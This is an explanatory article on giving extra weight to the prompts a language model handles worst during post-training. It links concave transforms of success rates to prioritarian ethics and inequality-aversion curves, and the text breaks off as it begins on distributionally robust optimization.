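# Giving extra weight to the prompts a language model handles worst

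## What a post-training objective averages over

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then continue training the model, which is called fine-tuning, in a series of shorter stages known as post-training. These stages turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems. Post-training usually maximises the average score over prompts, the questions and instructions in the training set. In a plain average, a point gained on a prompt that the model nearly always answers well counts as much as a point gained on one that it nearly always fails. Some newer methods instead give extra weight to the prompts that the model handles worst.

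### Prompts, rewards and success rates

A prompt is the text a user or dataset supplies, and a response is the text the model generates from it. The model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A reward is a number that scores a response. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. A loss is a number that training reduces. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves the objective fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction.

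The success rate, written $p$ and called the pass rate in many papers, is the probability that a response sampled from the model to a given prompt is correct or acceptable. It depends on both the model and the prompt, and it changes during training. Developers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by sampling several responses and counting the successes. For example, two correct responses out of eight give an estimate of 0.25. The estimate is crude for prompts with low success rates, which matter most here. At a true success rate of 0.05, all eight responses fail about 66% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

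Many tasks have no single right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training in which a judge model checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights, and adds up the score. A developer can set a pass mark on this score, which keeps the meaning of $p$, or can use the average score in place of $p$. The second choice needs care because, for instance, negative weights can push the score to zero or below, where a logarithm is undefined.

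### Three kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a good response supplied with each prompt. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text, which breaks into a sum over its tokens. This loss can be averaged over tokens or over examples. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model, says that the training software sometimes weighted every token equally and sometimes every example, depending on how it split up a batch. Equal weight per token gives a 900-token response nine times the weight of a 100-token one. The developers chose it because it generally worked better on their early data. Repeating a prompt also gives it extra weight, even if the loss contains no explicit weights. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes a mathematics dataset kept for the reasoning model in which each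 prompt recurs up to 16 times with different responses.

Training on preference pairs uses two responses to the same prompt, one of which a human or a model has preferred. An older route first trains a reward model to predict these preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, still trains against a reward model for open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and minimises

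$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model in training favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the developers built 200,000 such pairs by taking the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. Neither response came from the model in training, and the formula doesn't include that model's success rate $p$, so a developer who wants to weight pairs by $p$ has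 to measure it separately.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers does not need example responses to imitate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce it to a loop that samples prompts, has the model generate several responses to each, has an outside source label them good or bad, and fine-tunes the model on the labelled responses. For Olmo 3, the outside source was a program in most domains. In mathematics it compared the final answer with a reference answer, in coding it ran test cases, and in instruction following it returned 1 only if the response met every stated constraint. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so the method depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt equals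 the model's success rate $p$ on that prompt, so $p$ enters the objective directly.

Olmo 3 went through all three stages in the order given, but *What Broke & Why* reports that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip the preference stage.

### The objective and its gradient

Davis and Recht show that several popular reinforcement learning algorithms climb the same kind of objective, and differ in one function:

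$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,h(p_\theta(x))\,\big].$$

$\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\mathbb{E}_x$ the average over training prompts, and $p_\theta(x)$ the success rate on prompt $x$. The transform $h$ is increasing, so a higher success rate always scores better, and the choice of $h$ determines how much better.

The chain rule makes this exact. A small change in the parameters moves the success rate on a prompt by some amount, and moves $h(p)$ by that amount times the slope of $h$ at the current $p$. Averaging over prompts gives

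$$\nabla_\theta J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,h'(p_\theta(x))\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\,\big].$$

The update therefore multiplies each prompt's gradient, $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$, by its priority weight, $h'(p)$. The success rate $p_\theta(x)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$ is the average, over responses sampled from the model, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. In practice, this is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, with each prompt weighted by $h'(p)$.

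If $h$ is a straight line, its slope is constant, so every gain has equal weight and the objective is the ordinary average success rate, as in the classic algorithm REINFORCE. If $h$ is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, its slope falls as $p$ rises, so gains at low $p$ count for more. A convex $h$ favours prompts the model already handles well. Only the ratios between slopes matter, because doubling $h$ everywhere has the same effect as doubling the step size.

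Take three prompts with success rates of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, and suppose that each gains 0.02.

| Success rate | Gain in $h$ if $h(p)=p$ | Gain in $h$ if $h(p)=\log p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.0200 | 0.3365 |
| 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.0200 | 0.0392 |
| 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.0200 | 0.0208 |
| Total | 0.0600 | 0.3965 |

The two totals are in different units, so only each prompt's share of the total can be compared. Under the straight line, each prompt accounts for a third of the total. Under the natural logarithm, the worst-handled prompt accounts for 85%. The logarithm rewards proportional change, so going from 0.05 to 0.07 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.70. An update can also improve one objective while worsening the other. For example, if an update raises the first prompt from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers the third from 0.95 to 0.85, the summed success rate falls by 0.08, but the summed logarithm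 rises by about 0.23.

The slope determines how much a gain is worth, but not how readily training produces one. In a toy case where a single adjustable score sets a prompt's success rate $p$ through the logistic function, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.0475 for a prompt at 0.05 and 0.25 for one at 0.50, so training on the plain average pushes the middle prompt about five times as hard as the low one, even though equal gains on the two prompts count equally in the average. With the logarithm, the gradient becomes $1-p$, and the low prompt gets the harder push, at 0.95 compared with 0.50. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) derives the same factors for the probability of a target token in supervised fine-tuning. In this toy case, a plain average therefore gives the hardest prompts very little of the training signal.

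### Where the weight enters

A developer can weight a prompt through the loss, through how often training draws it, or through how many responses the model samples for it. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches by splitting the total weight into two factors, one on the gradient and one on the sampling, whose product must equal $h'(p)$.

Weighting the loss is the simplest method to implement, since the code multiplies each prompt's contribution by a number. It works in all three kinds of post-training. In reinforcement learning, however, it does nothing for a prompt whose sampled responses all failed, because there is no successful response to reinforce and the prompt's contribution is zero whatever its weight.

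Changing how often training draws a prompt has the same effect, on average, as changing its weight. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weighted update points in the same direction as an unweighted one on a changed mix of prompts, in which each prompt's frequency is multiplied by its weight. For the three prompts above, using the logarithm is equivalent to drawing the one with a success rate of 0.05 about 87% of the time instead of a third of the time. Dropping a prompt gives it a weight of zero. Before reinforcement learning on the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, the developers sampled eight responses per prompt and removed every prompt with a success rate above 62.5%, though they did this for efficiency rather than to prioritise harder prompts. Other schedules favour prompts of intermediate difficulty. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) describes one that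 starts with problems on which the model got three to five answers right.

Only reinforcement learning can adjust the number of responses per prompt, because the other two kinds of training use fixed texts. Of the three possible adjustments, this one takes the most computation, but it is the only one that makes a rare success more likely to turn up within a single visit to a prompt. At a success rate of 0.05, it takes 59 responses to have a 95% chance of at least one correct one. But extra responses add weight only if the code sums over them. If it averages within each prompt first, they make the gradient less noisy and can leave its expected size unchanged. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of responses to reduce noise in the update, not to give a prompt priority.

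The weight can also be split between sampling and the loss. For the logarithm, whose weight is $1/p$, Xiong and colleagues sample responses in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$ and multiply the gradient by another $1/\sqrt{p}$. A prompt at 0.05 then gets about 3.2 times as many responses as one at 0.50 and a multiplier about 3.2 times as large, which together give the full factor of ten. Applying all of $1/p$ in both the loss and the sampling would give a factor of a hundred. This mistake is easy to make when different parts of a training pipeline each favour hard prompts.

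### The question and the decisions it involves

Researchers disagree about whether gains on the prompts that a model handles worst should count for more, and about how a developer should make them do so. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform over the plain average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the logarithm is the principled choice because it is already the standard objective in supervised learning. Sun and colleagues reply that the statistical guarantees behind that standard assume a fixed population of data, whereas here the data change with the model. They conclude that the right weights depend on what the designer wants. Their view seems sounder, but it leaves the designer with a value judgement, which keeping the plain average does not avoid. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, observe that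 any unweighted average, including accuracy, already implies a position on how benefits should be distributed across a population, so the plain average needs as much justification as any transform.

The first decision is therefore a moral one. Philosophers developed the idea that benefits to the worse off matter more with people in mind, and the developer has to decide whether it also applies to prompts. If it does, or if there are other grounds for extra weight, the developer has to choose how steeply the weight rises as performance falls, and whether it applies to single prompts or to groups of users, languages or domains. The weights also have to suit the kind of fine-tuning in use. Some low-scoring prompts should get no extra weight, such as those with a wrong reference answer. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training harder on one can lower the success rate on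 others. The developer needs to know how large that loss is before judging whether the weighted model is better.

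## Whether priority to the worse off applies to prompts

### Prioritarianism and its rivals

Prioritarianism began as a view about benefits to people. In *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture that brought the view to philosophers' attention, Parfit (1995) argued that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. His main example, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is a parent who has to move the family either to a city, where a disabled child can get special treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy child will flourish.

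Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority* (2018), put numbers on a version with two children. In the city, healthy Ann's life goes at level 60 and disabled Ben's at 39. In the suburb, Ann is at 70 and Ben at 30. A unit is an equal benefit wherever on the scale it falls. Utilitarians add up well-being, so they choose the suburb, by 100 to 99. Prioritarians first pass each person's well-being $w_i$ through an increasing, concave function $g$ and then add up the results:

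$$\sum_i g(w_i).$$

If $g$ is the square root, the city scores higher, 13.99 to 13.84. The transform $h$ has the same shape as $g$ but applies to a prompt's success rate instead of a person's well-being.

The view doesn't fix how much priority the worse off should get. Parfit's figures for Nagel's case are 20 and 10 in the city and 25 and 9 in the suburb, and adding up either their square roots or their logarithms still favours the suburb. Parfit left the amount of priority to judgement, while economists usually express it as a single number, as in Atkinson's formula.

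The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) identifies prioritarianism by three conditions. First, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and the gap between them shrinks. Second, people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. Third, if one outcome is better than another, it stays better when everyone's well-being changes by a small enough amount. Prioritarian rankings are the only ones that meet all three conditions among those that are impartial, depend only on well-being, and place an outcome higher whenever someone gains and nobody loses.

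Utilitarianism fails the transfer condition, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Maximin, in the refined form that breaks ties by looking at the next worst off, fails the last condition. It favors using a pill to stop one person's headaches from getting slightly worse over curing thousands of slightly better-off people of a serious illness. Sufficientarianism sets a threshold of well-being and gives people below it absolute priority over people above it. Above the threshold, equal gains count equally, so a transfer from the super-rich to the merely rich is no improvement on this view.

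Egalitarians often agree with prioritarians about what to do, but for a different reason. They think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. A prioritarian cares about how well off Ben is, regardless of how he compares with Ann. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were below them.

The difference shows up when inequality falls without anyone gaining. If the sighted went blind, the inequality between them and the blind would disappear, so an egalitarian has to say the change was in one way good, even if it was bad overall. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. Otsuka and Voorhoeve are not persuaded by it, since they think the change does remove some unfairness. The objection is much harder to dismiss for prompts, because nobody is treated more fairly when a model gets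 worse at easy arithmetic and no better at anything else. A penalty on the gap between groups can reward that change, whereas an increasing transform always counts it as a loss.

Priority is also easy to confuse with diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of an extra dollar to do more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Utilitarians accept that the poor person's benefit is larger, but prioritarians add that benefits of the same size matter more when they go to the worse off. A developer who gives more weight to gains at low success rates may believe only that those gains are more useful. Suppose a user can recognise a right answer and is willing to ask up to eight times. Raising the success rate from 0.05 to 0.07 lifts her chance of getting a right answer from about 34% to 44%, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 does almost nothing for her. For a user who can't check the answers,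 gains at high success rates may be more useful, because a model that is right 99% of the time can work unsupervised, unlike one that is right 60% of the time. Even a strict utilitarian would consider these differences in usefulness when setting the weights.

### Priority when the outcome is uncertain

A prompt's success rate is a probability, so the most relevant part of prioritarianism here is how it treats risk. Ex post prioritarianism applies the concave function to how well off each person ends up, then takes the expected total. Ex ante prioritarianism applies the function to each person's expected well-being.

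Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, criticized the priority view using cases in which only one person has anything at stake. In their later version, a parent has one child, Cathy, who has an even chance of staying healthy or of developing Ben's disability. The possible levels are the same as before, 60 or 39 in the city and 70 or 30 in the suburb. Her expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root must choose the city, which is the worse bet for the only person affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent may choose the suburb and could justify the choice to Cathy, however her health turned out, as the best bet for her. Nobody could justify the suburb to Ben in this way, because he never stood to gain from it. They object that ex post prioritarians treat one person's possible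 futures as if they were separate people with competing claims.

Ex ante prioritarians avoid this objection but face another. Suppose a parent has two children, Frank and Gwyneth, and knows that exactly one of them will become disabled, but not which. Each child's expected well-being is again 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city, so an ex ante prioritarian picks the suburb. But the child who becomes disabled will have a well-being of 30 there instead of 39 in the city, while the other will have 70 instead of 60. Once the parent learns which child is disabled, the case is the same as Ann and Ben's.

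| Case | Ex post (square root) | Ex ante (square root) | Otsuka and Voorhoeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann healthy, Ben disabled | City | City | City |
| Cathy, even chance of either | City | Suburb | Suburb permissible |
| Frank or Gwyneth disabled, unknown which | City | Suburb | City |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a gamble is worth its expected well-being to the person who faces it, every prioritarian rule will either sometimes pick an option that is worse in expectation for everyone or sometimes pick one that is worse however things turn out.

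Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies with a case about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is very badly off and the other very well off, but nobody knows which is which. A helper can give a benefit to the badly-off one or a slightly larger benefit to the well-off one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the helper should choose the smaller benefit. Parfit then takes Ted out of the case. Tom has the same chances and the same possible benefits as before, so if he could have complained about the helper choosing the larger benefit then, he can complain about it now. Parfit adds that someone choosing for a stranger whose wishes are unknown should be more cautious than the stranger would need to be. If Tom can say that he prefers to gamble on the larger benefit, a helper should respect that.

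The reply is convincing about Tom's own position but less so about competing claims, since with Ted gone nobody else gains from Tom's loss. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) takes Parfit's side. *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that the priority view survives the one-person cases, but that its defenders can then no longer use the levelling-down objection against egalitarians. They can't easily object that levelling down is better for no one when their own view can favour what is in expectation better for no one. *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) goes further, describing acts that prioritarians would have to recommend even though they increase inequality, lower total well-being and leave everyone worse off in expectation.

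Parfit also suggested that both expected and final well-being should get priority. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this hybrid more plausible than giving priority to either one alone, though they think it still gives the wrong answer in some one-person cases.

### Prompts and the people who send them

A prompt has no well-being, so it doesn't benefit from a correct answer. The transfer condition loses its appeal when applied to prompts without regard to the people who send them. Suppose training lowers the success rate on one prompt from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises it on another from 0.3 to 0.4, and users send the two equally often. Users get as many correct answers as before, on average. Whether the change is an improvement depends on who the users are and what the answers are worth to them.

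It helps to write down what a prioritarian would weight if she could see the users. Let user $i$ have well-being $b_i$ from everything else in life, send prompt $x$ on $n_i(x)$ occasions, and gain $v_i(x)$ from each correct answer. Her expected well-being is

$$W_i = b_i + \sum_x n_i(x)\,v_i(x)\,p(x).$$

If the aim is to maximise $\sum_i g(W_i)$, a small gain in the success rate of prompt $x$ has the weight

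$$\sum_i g'(W_i)\,n_i(x)\,v_i(x).$$

The success rate $p(x)$ affects this weight only through $W_i$, where it is one small term among many. The weight will usually depend far more on how often people send the prompt, how much they need the answer and how well their lives are going otherwise.

Suppose a comfortable researcher at level 100 sends a mathematics prompt that the model answers correctly 5% of the time, and a struggling tenant at level 25 asks about an eviction notice and gets a good answer 95% of the time. Each sends one prompt, and a correct answer is worth one unit to either of them. With the square root as $g$, a gain on the tenant's prompt counts about twice as much as the same gain on the researcher's. A logarithm applied to the success rates reverses the order, counting a gain on the researcher's prompt 19 times as much as the same gain on the tenant's.

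Many training prompts have no user at all, such as competition problems in a mathematics dataset. Others come from users who send hundreds of prompts, most of which the model handles well. Parfit considered a similar problem when he asked whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the moment, or needs that are more urgent. He imagined a choice between a treatment that slightly eases a painful illness of the rich and seaside holidays that would benefit the poor more. Someone who still favours the treatment gives priority to needs over people. Parfit didn't think this position was absurd, but he set it aside because it was so different from the priority view. Weighting by prompt is closer to priority for needs than to priority for people, but a low success rate doesn't show that a need is urgent, since a model can also fail at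 a hard but trivial riddle.

A low success rate can still serve as a proxy for being badly off if three conditions hold. First, the prompts the model handles badly must come mostly from different people than the ones it handles well. Second, those people must be worse off overall, either because the failures themselves do serious damage or because poor service goes along with other disadvantages. Third, a correct answer must be worth roughly as much to them as to others, or the weights must allow for the difference. Speakers of a language the model handles badly might meet all three conditions if they get poor answers to nearly everything and have no other source of help. Even then, their language is what identifies them, and the success rate of any single prompt is only a noisy indicator. The conditions fail for a set of Olympiad problems and for an occasional difficult request from someone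 the model otherwise serves well. A developer who can link prompts to accounts can check some of this before justifying the weights on moral grounds.

Machine-learning researchers who borrow from welfare economics have mostly attached welfare to people. Rosenfeld and Xu define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\big],$$

where $x$ describes a person, $y$ is the true label, $u$ is what the person gets out of the policy $\pi$, and $w(x)$ is a weight that a planner picks. Their example is a school that trains a model to predict which students extra help will get through an exam. A model chosen for accuracy takes no account of who gets the help, or of how much passing would mean to each student. They draw on a 2018 paper by Heidari and colleagues for the point that fairness constraints can equalise benefits but can't express how much benefit there is in total, which a welfare function can.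 The weight in this formula depends on who the person is. To make it prioritarian, the planner would have to let it fall as the person's own level of well-being rises.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply the same approach to language model alignment. They average each person's welfare over all the queries the model will face once deployed before combining people, so priority can go to a person but not to a query. They measure welfare as the utility a person gets from the model's choices, compared with picking at random between two options. If utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, as they assume, finding the model that maximises a weighted sum of these welfares is a linear optimisation problem. They can also limit how much any individual or group may lose, and protecting the worst-off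 person as far as possible is a special case. They tested the methods on real human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The person is the right unit for a moral argument, but using it requires knowing what individual people want, which the usual training sets don't record.

### What a concave function of the success rate amounts to

Suppose each prompt did come from a different person, all equally well off in other respects, and a correct answer were all that mattered. The developer would still have to choose between ex post and ex ante priority. With rewards of 0 or 1, the ex post version changes nothing. Apply any increasing function $h$ to the reward $R$ of each single response and take the average:

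$$\mathbb{E}[h(R)] = p\,h(1) + (1-p)\,h(0) = h(0) + \big(h(1)-h(0)\big)\,p.$$

This is linear in $p$. Every response scores either 0 or 1, so the shape of $h$ between those values has no effect on training. The developer ends up with the plain average on a different scale.

With graded rewards such as rubric scores, a developer can give priority to the worst responses, for example by averaging the square roots of the scores. Suppose one model's responses always score 0.5, while another's score 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Both average 0.5, but the average square root is 0.71 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. With right-or-wrong answers, a developer can get a curve only by applying $h$ to the success rate itself, $h(\mathbb{E}[R]) = h(p)$, which is an ex ante view.

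Suppose we apply $h$ to each prompt's success rate and add up the results. Because $h$ is increasing, a model with a lower success rate on every prompt never gets a higher total, so Ord's counterexample doesn't apply. But the method still has the problem of Frank and Gwyneth. Imagine 1,000 people who send one prompt each. Model A has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly. Model B always answers 600 of them correctly and always fails the other 400. If $h$ is the square root, A scores 707 and B scores 600, so by this measure the developer should prefer A. Yet A, which spreads the chances more evenly, will almost certainly leave more people with a wrong answer, about 500 compared with 400 for B.

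The verdict changes when people repeat the same kind of prompt. If each of the 1,000 people sends it 100 times, model A gives everyone about 50 correct answers, and model B gives 400 people none. If we then take the square root of the share of correct answers each person receives and add up the results, model A scores about 706 and model B scores 600, so ex post and ex ante priority now agree. Over many uses, a person's success rate measures how well the model has served them, as well as their chance of a correct answer. The moral case for a concave transform is therefore much stronger when the same people repeatedly meet the same failure.

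The one-person objection also applies when a single user sends several prompts. The logarithm favours an update that raises the success rate on one prompt from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers it on another from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the sum falls. If one user sends both prompts, the update cuts her expected number of correct answers from 1.00 to 0.92. If the two answers are worth the same to her, the update is worse for her and better for nobody. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's complaint fits this case exactly, since the transform treats two requests from one person as if they were competing claims from different people. Parfit's reply is little help, because it concerned a person who might turn out to be badly off, and this user is equally well off whichever of her prompts fails. To avoid the problem, a developer would have to average over each user's prompts before applying the concave function.

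### The case for the plain average

The best moral argument for leaving prompts unweighted comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who asked what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, a person who wants the highest expected well-being will choose the outcome with the highest average well-being. Prioritarians can answer that she might be averse to risk, which would put a concave function back into the sum. But if each person gets one response that is either right or wrong, the concave function doesn't change her choice, as with ex post priority. Even a very cautious chooser picks the model most likely to answer her correctly, which is the one with the highest average success rate.

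Parfit rejects using imagined ignorance to justify a policy. If a policy puts a heavy burden on one person for the sake of small benefits to many who are better off, we can't justify it to her by saying that she would have accepted the risk before she knew who she was. This objection is persuasive for people whom the model keeps failing. It has little force for an ordinary user with varied requests, because she really doesn't know which of her next hundred prompts will be hard, and she can use the average to estimate how many correct answers to expect.

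Harsanyi's second argument is a theorem. If a planner's choices under uncertainty satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the planner is indifferent whenever everyone affected is, then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. The theorem lets different people have different weights, but each weight must be constant. It therefore rules out the prioritarian's weights, which fall as a person becomes better off, unless well-being and utility under risk are different quantities.

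A more practical argument is based on frequency of use. The success rate averaged over the prompts users send is the share of requests the model gets right. Suppose people send one prompt a thousand times as often as another, and the training set contains each of them once. The common prompt has a success rate of 0.95 and the rare one 0.05. A gain of 0.01 on the common prompt produces a thousand times as many extra correct answers as the same gain on the rare one, but the logarithm gives 19 times as much weight to the gain on the rare prompt. This supports an average weighted by use over both the logarithm and a plain average over the training set, which treats the two gains as equal. Weighting by use seems the right moral default where low-scoring prompts are scattered across users who are mostly well served.

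### Reasons for extra weight that do not depend on priority

A developer who rejects all of the above as reasons for weighting can still want to weight, partly because nobody knows exactly what users will ask. Wojtowicz and colleagues distinguish the distribution of training queries from that of deployment queries, and the two can differ a great deal. Suppose one model has success rates of 0.90 and 0.30 on an easier and a harder type of prompt, and another has 0.70 and 0.45. The first is better on an equal mix, by 0.600 to 0.575, but the second is better once the harder type makes up more than about 57% of use. If the mix is unknown, putting some extra weight on the harder type protects against the chance that it turns out to be common. Past usage logs are only a partial guide to the mix, because people tend to stop asking for things that a model keeps getting wrong. If the developer does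 know the mix, this reason no longer applies, and the weights should follow frequency.

The other reason for extra weight is faster learning. Under a plain average, the hardest prompts can get so little of the training signal that the model barely improves on them for a long time. Extra weight early on may bring the model to a level where it improves on them readily, and the final average could then be higher than unweighted training would have reached with the same computation. It could also be lower if the model can't learn the hard prompts or if learning them worsens its performance on others.

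Both reasons are easier to test than the moral one. Weights meant to speed up learning have failed if the unweighted average ends up lower, and the developer can drop them once they are no longer needed. Weights meant as insurance must improve performance on mixes of prompts other than the training mix. A developer who weights prompts for the sake of badly served people may accept a lower average, but has to show that those people exist and that the model now serves them better.

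## Choosing how steeply weight rises as performance falls

Favouring badly handled prompts requires choosing how much extra weight to give them. The logarithm gives a prompt at 0.05 19 times the weight of a prompt at 0.95, but other ratios are possible. Economists set the ratio by choosing how sharply to curve the function that converts well-being into moral value, while statisticians train against an unfavourable mix of data. In one important case, the two methods give the same weights.

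### Atkinson's family of curves

The economist Anthony Atkinson published a popular family of curves in 1970 as part of a method for measuring income inequality. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, point out that the same curves work for well-being. Let $u$ be how well the model does on a prompt, on a scale that starts at zero. For right-or-wrong answers, $u$ is the success rate $p$. The transform and its slope are

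$$h_\varepsilon(u)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon} & \varepsilon\neq 1\\[2mm] \log u & \varepsilon=1\end{cases}\qquad\qquad h_\varepsilon'(u)=u^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The inequality aversion is $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$ every gain has the same weight, so the rule is the plain average. At $\varepsilon=1$ the transform is the logarithm. As $\varepsilon$ grows without limit, the lowest level outweighs everything else and the rule approaches maximin.

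| $\varepsilon$ | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.9 | Uniform success rate of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 1.23 | 0.23 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. A gain at 0.1 counts $9^\varepsilon$ times as much as the same gain at 0.9, so the ratio is 3 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 9 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 81 at $\varepsilon=2$. With $\varepsilon=2$, raising performance on one prompt from 0.100 to 0.101 outweighs lowering it on another from 0.90 to 0.83.

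The last column gives what Atkinson called the equally distributed equivalent, which is the success rate that would earn the same score if all three prompts had it instead of their actual rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean of the actual rates is 0.5, but a developer who accepts $\varepsilon=1$ should be willing to swap this model for one that gets 0.36 on every prompt. This column may be the easiest way to see what accepting a value of $\varepsilon$ implies, because it is in the same units as the success rate.

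### Why the zero point matters

For any positive $\varepsilon$, the weight $u^{-\varepsilon}$ grows without bound as $u$ approaches zero. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, describe zero as a "point of absolute priority" for this reason. With $\varepsilon=1$, a prompt at 0.001 gets 500 times the weight of one at 0.5, and with $\varepsilon=2$ it gets 250,000 times as much. A developer therefore needs a good reason for where they set zero on the performance scale.

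Moving the zero point can reverse which option ranks higher. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel, 2021) shows this with two equally miserable people. A planner can give each of them 1 unit of well-being or give one of them 3 units. If their present level counts as zero, the resulting levels are 1 and 1 or 0 and 3, and the sum of square roots is higher for helping both (2.00 against 1.73). If zero is set 100 units lower, with no change in the people themselves, the levels become 101 and 101 or 100 and 103, and the sum is higher for giving one person 3 units (20.15 against 20.10).

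With Atkinson's curves, the weights depend on which level of performance counts as zero. A success rate can be measured from zero correct answers or from the rate expected from random guessing, which is 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options. The logarithm gives a question at 0.30 about 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.80 when both are measured from zero, but 11 times the weight when they are measured from the guessing rate, which puts them at 0.05 and 0.55. Questions on which the model does worse than guessing would then have negative levels, for which the logarithm is undefined. Scores from a reward model have no natural zero, so Atkinson's curves don't suit them.

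The Kolm-Pollak family avoids the problem by making weight depend on differences between levels instead of ratios:

$$h_\kappa(u)=-e^{-\kappa u},\qquad h_\kappa'(u)=\kappa\,e^{-\kappa u}.$$

Adding the same constant to every level multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so their ratios don't depend on where zero is set. Levels can also be negative. To give 0.1 nine times the weight of 0.9, as the logarithm does, a developer would set $\kappa$ to about 2.75. A prompt at 0.5 then gets three times the weight of one at 0.9, compared with 1.8 times under the logarithm. A prompt at zero gets about 12 times the weight of one at 0.9, whereas under the logarithm the weight grows without limit as the level approaches zero.

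The exponential family's drawback is that $\kappa$ depends on the unit of measurement. If scores run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the developer has to divide $\kappa$ by 100 to keep the same weights. Adler and Treich consider this kind of dependence a strong argument for Atkinson's family, the only prioritarian one whose rankings stay the same when everyone's well-being is multiplied by a constant. Nebel disagrees, arguing that a welfare function should apply to quantities with units, such as 2 utils, and not to bare numbers. The dispute hardly matters for success rates, because nobody is free to rescale a probability, and Nebel notes that measurement theorists sometimes class probability as having an absolute scale. A developer can choose between the families by asking whether raising a success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 should count as much as raising it from 0.40 to 0.80, as it does under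 the logarithm. Counting them equally seems hard to defend for a user who needs a right answer, and estimates near zero are also the least reliable, so the exponential family's bounded weights look safer for prompts.

### Training against an adversary

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to insure against an unknown mix of prompts. The developer imagines an adversary who changes the proportions in the training set to make the model look as bad as possible. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, write the contest as

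$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in Q}\;\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-\nu\,D(q\,\|\,\text{uniform})\Big].$$

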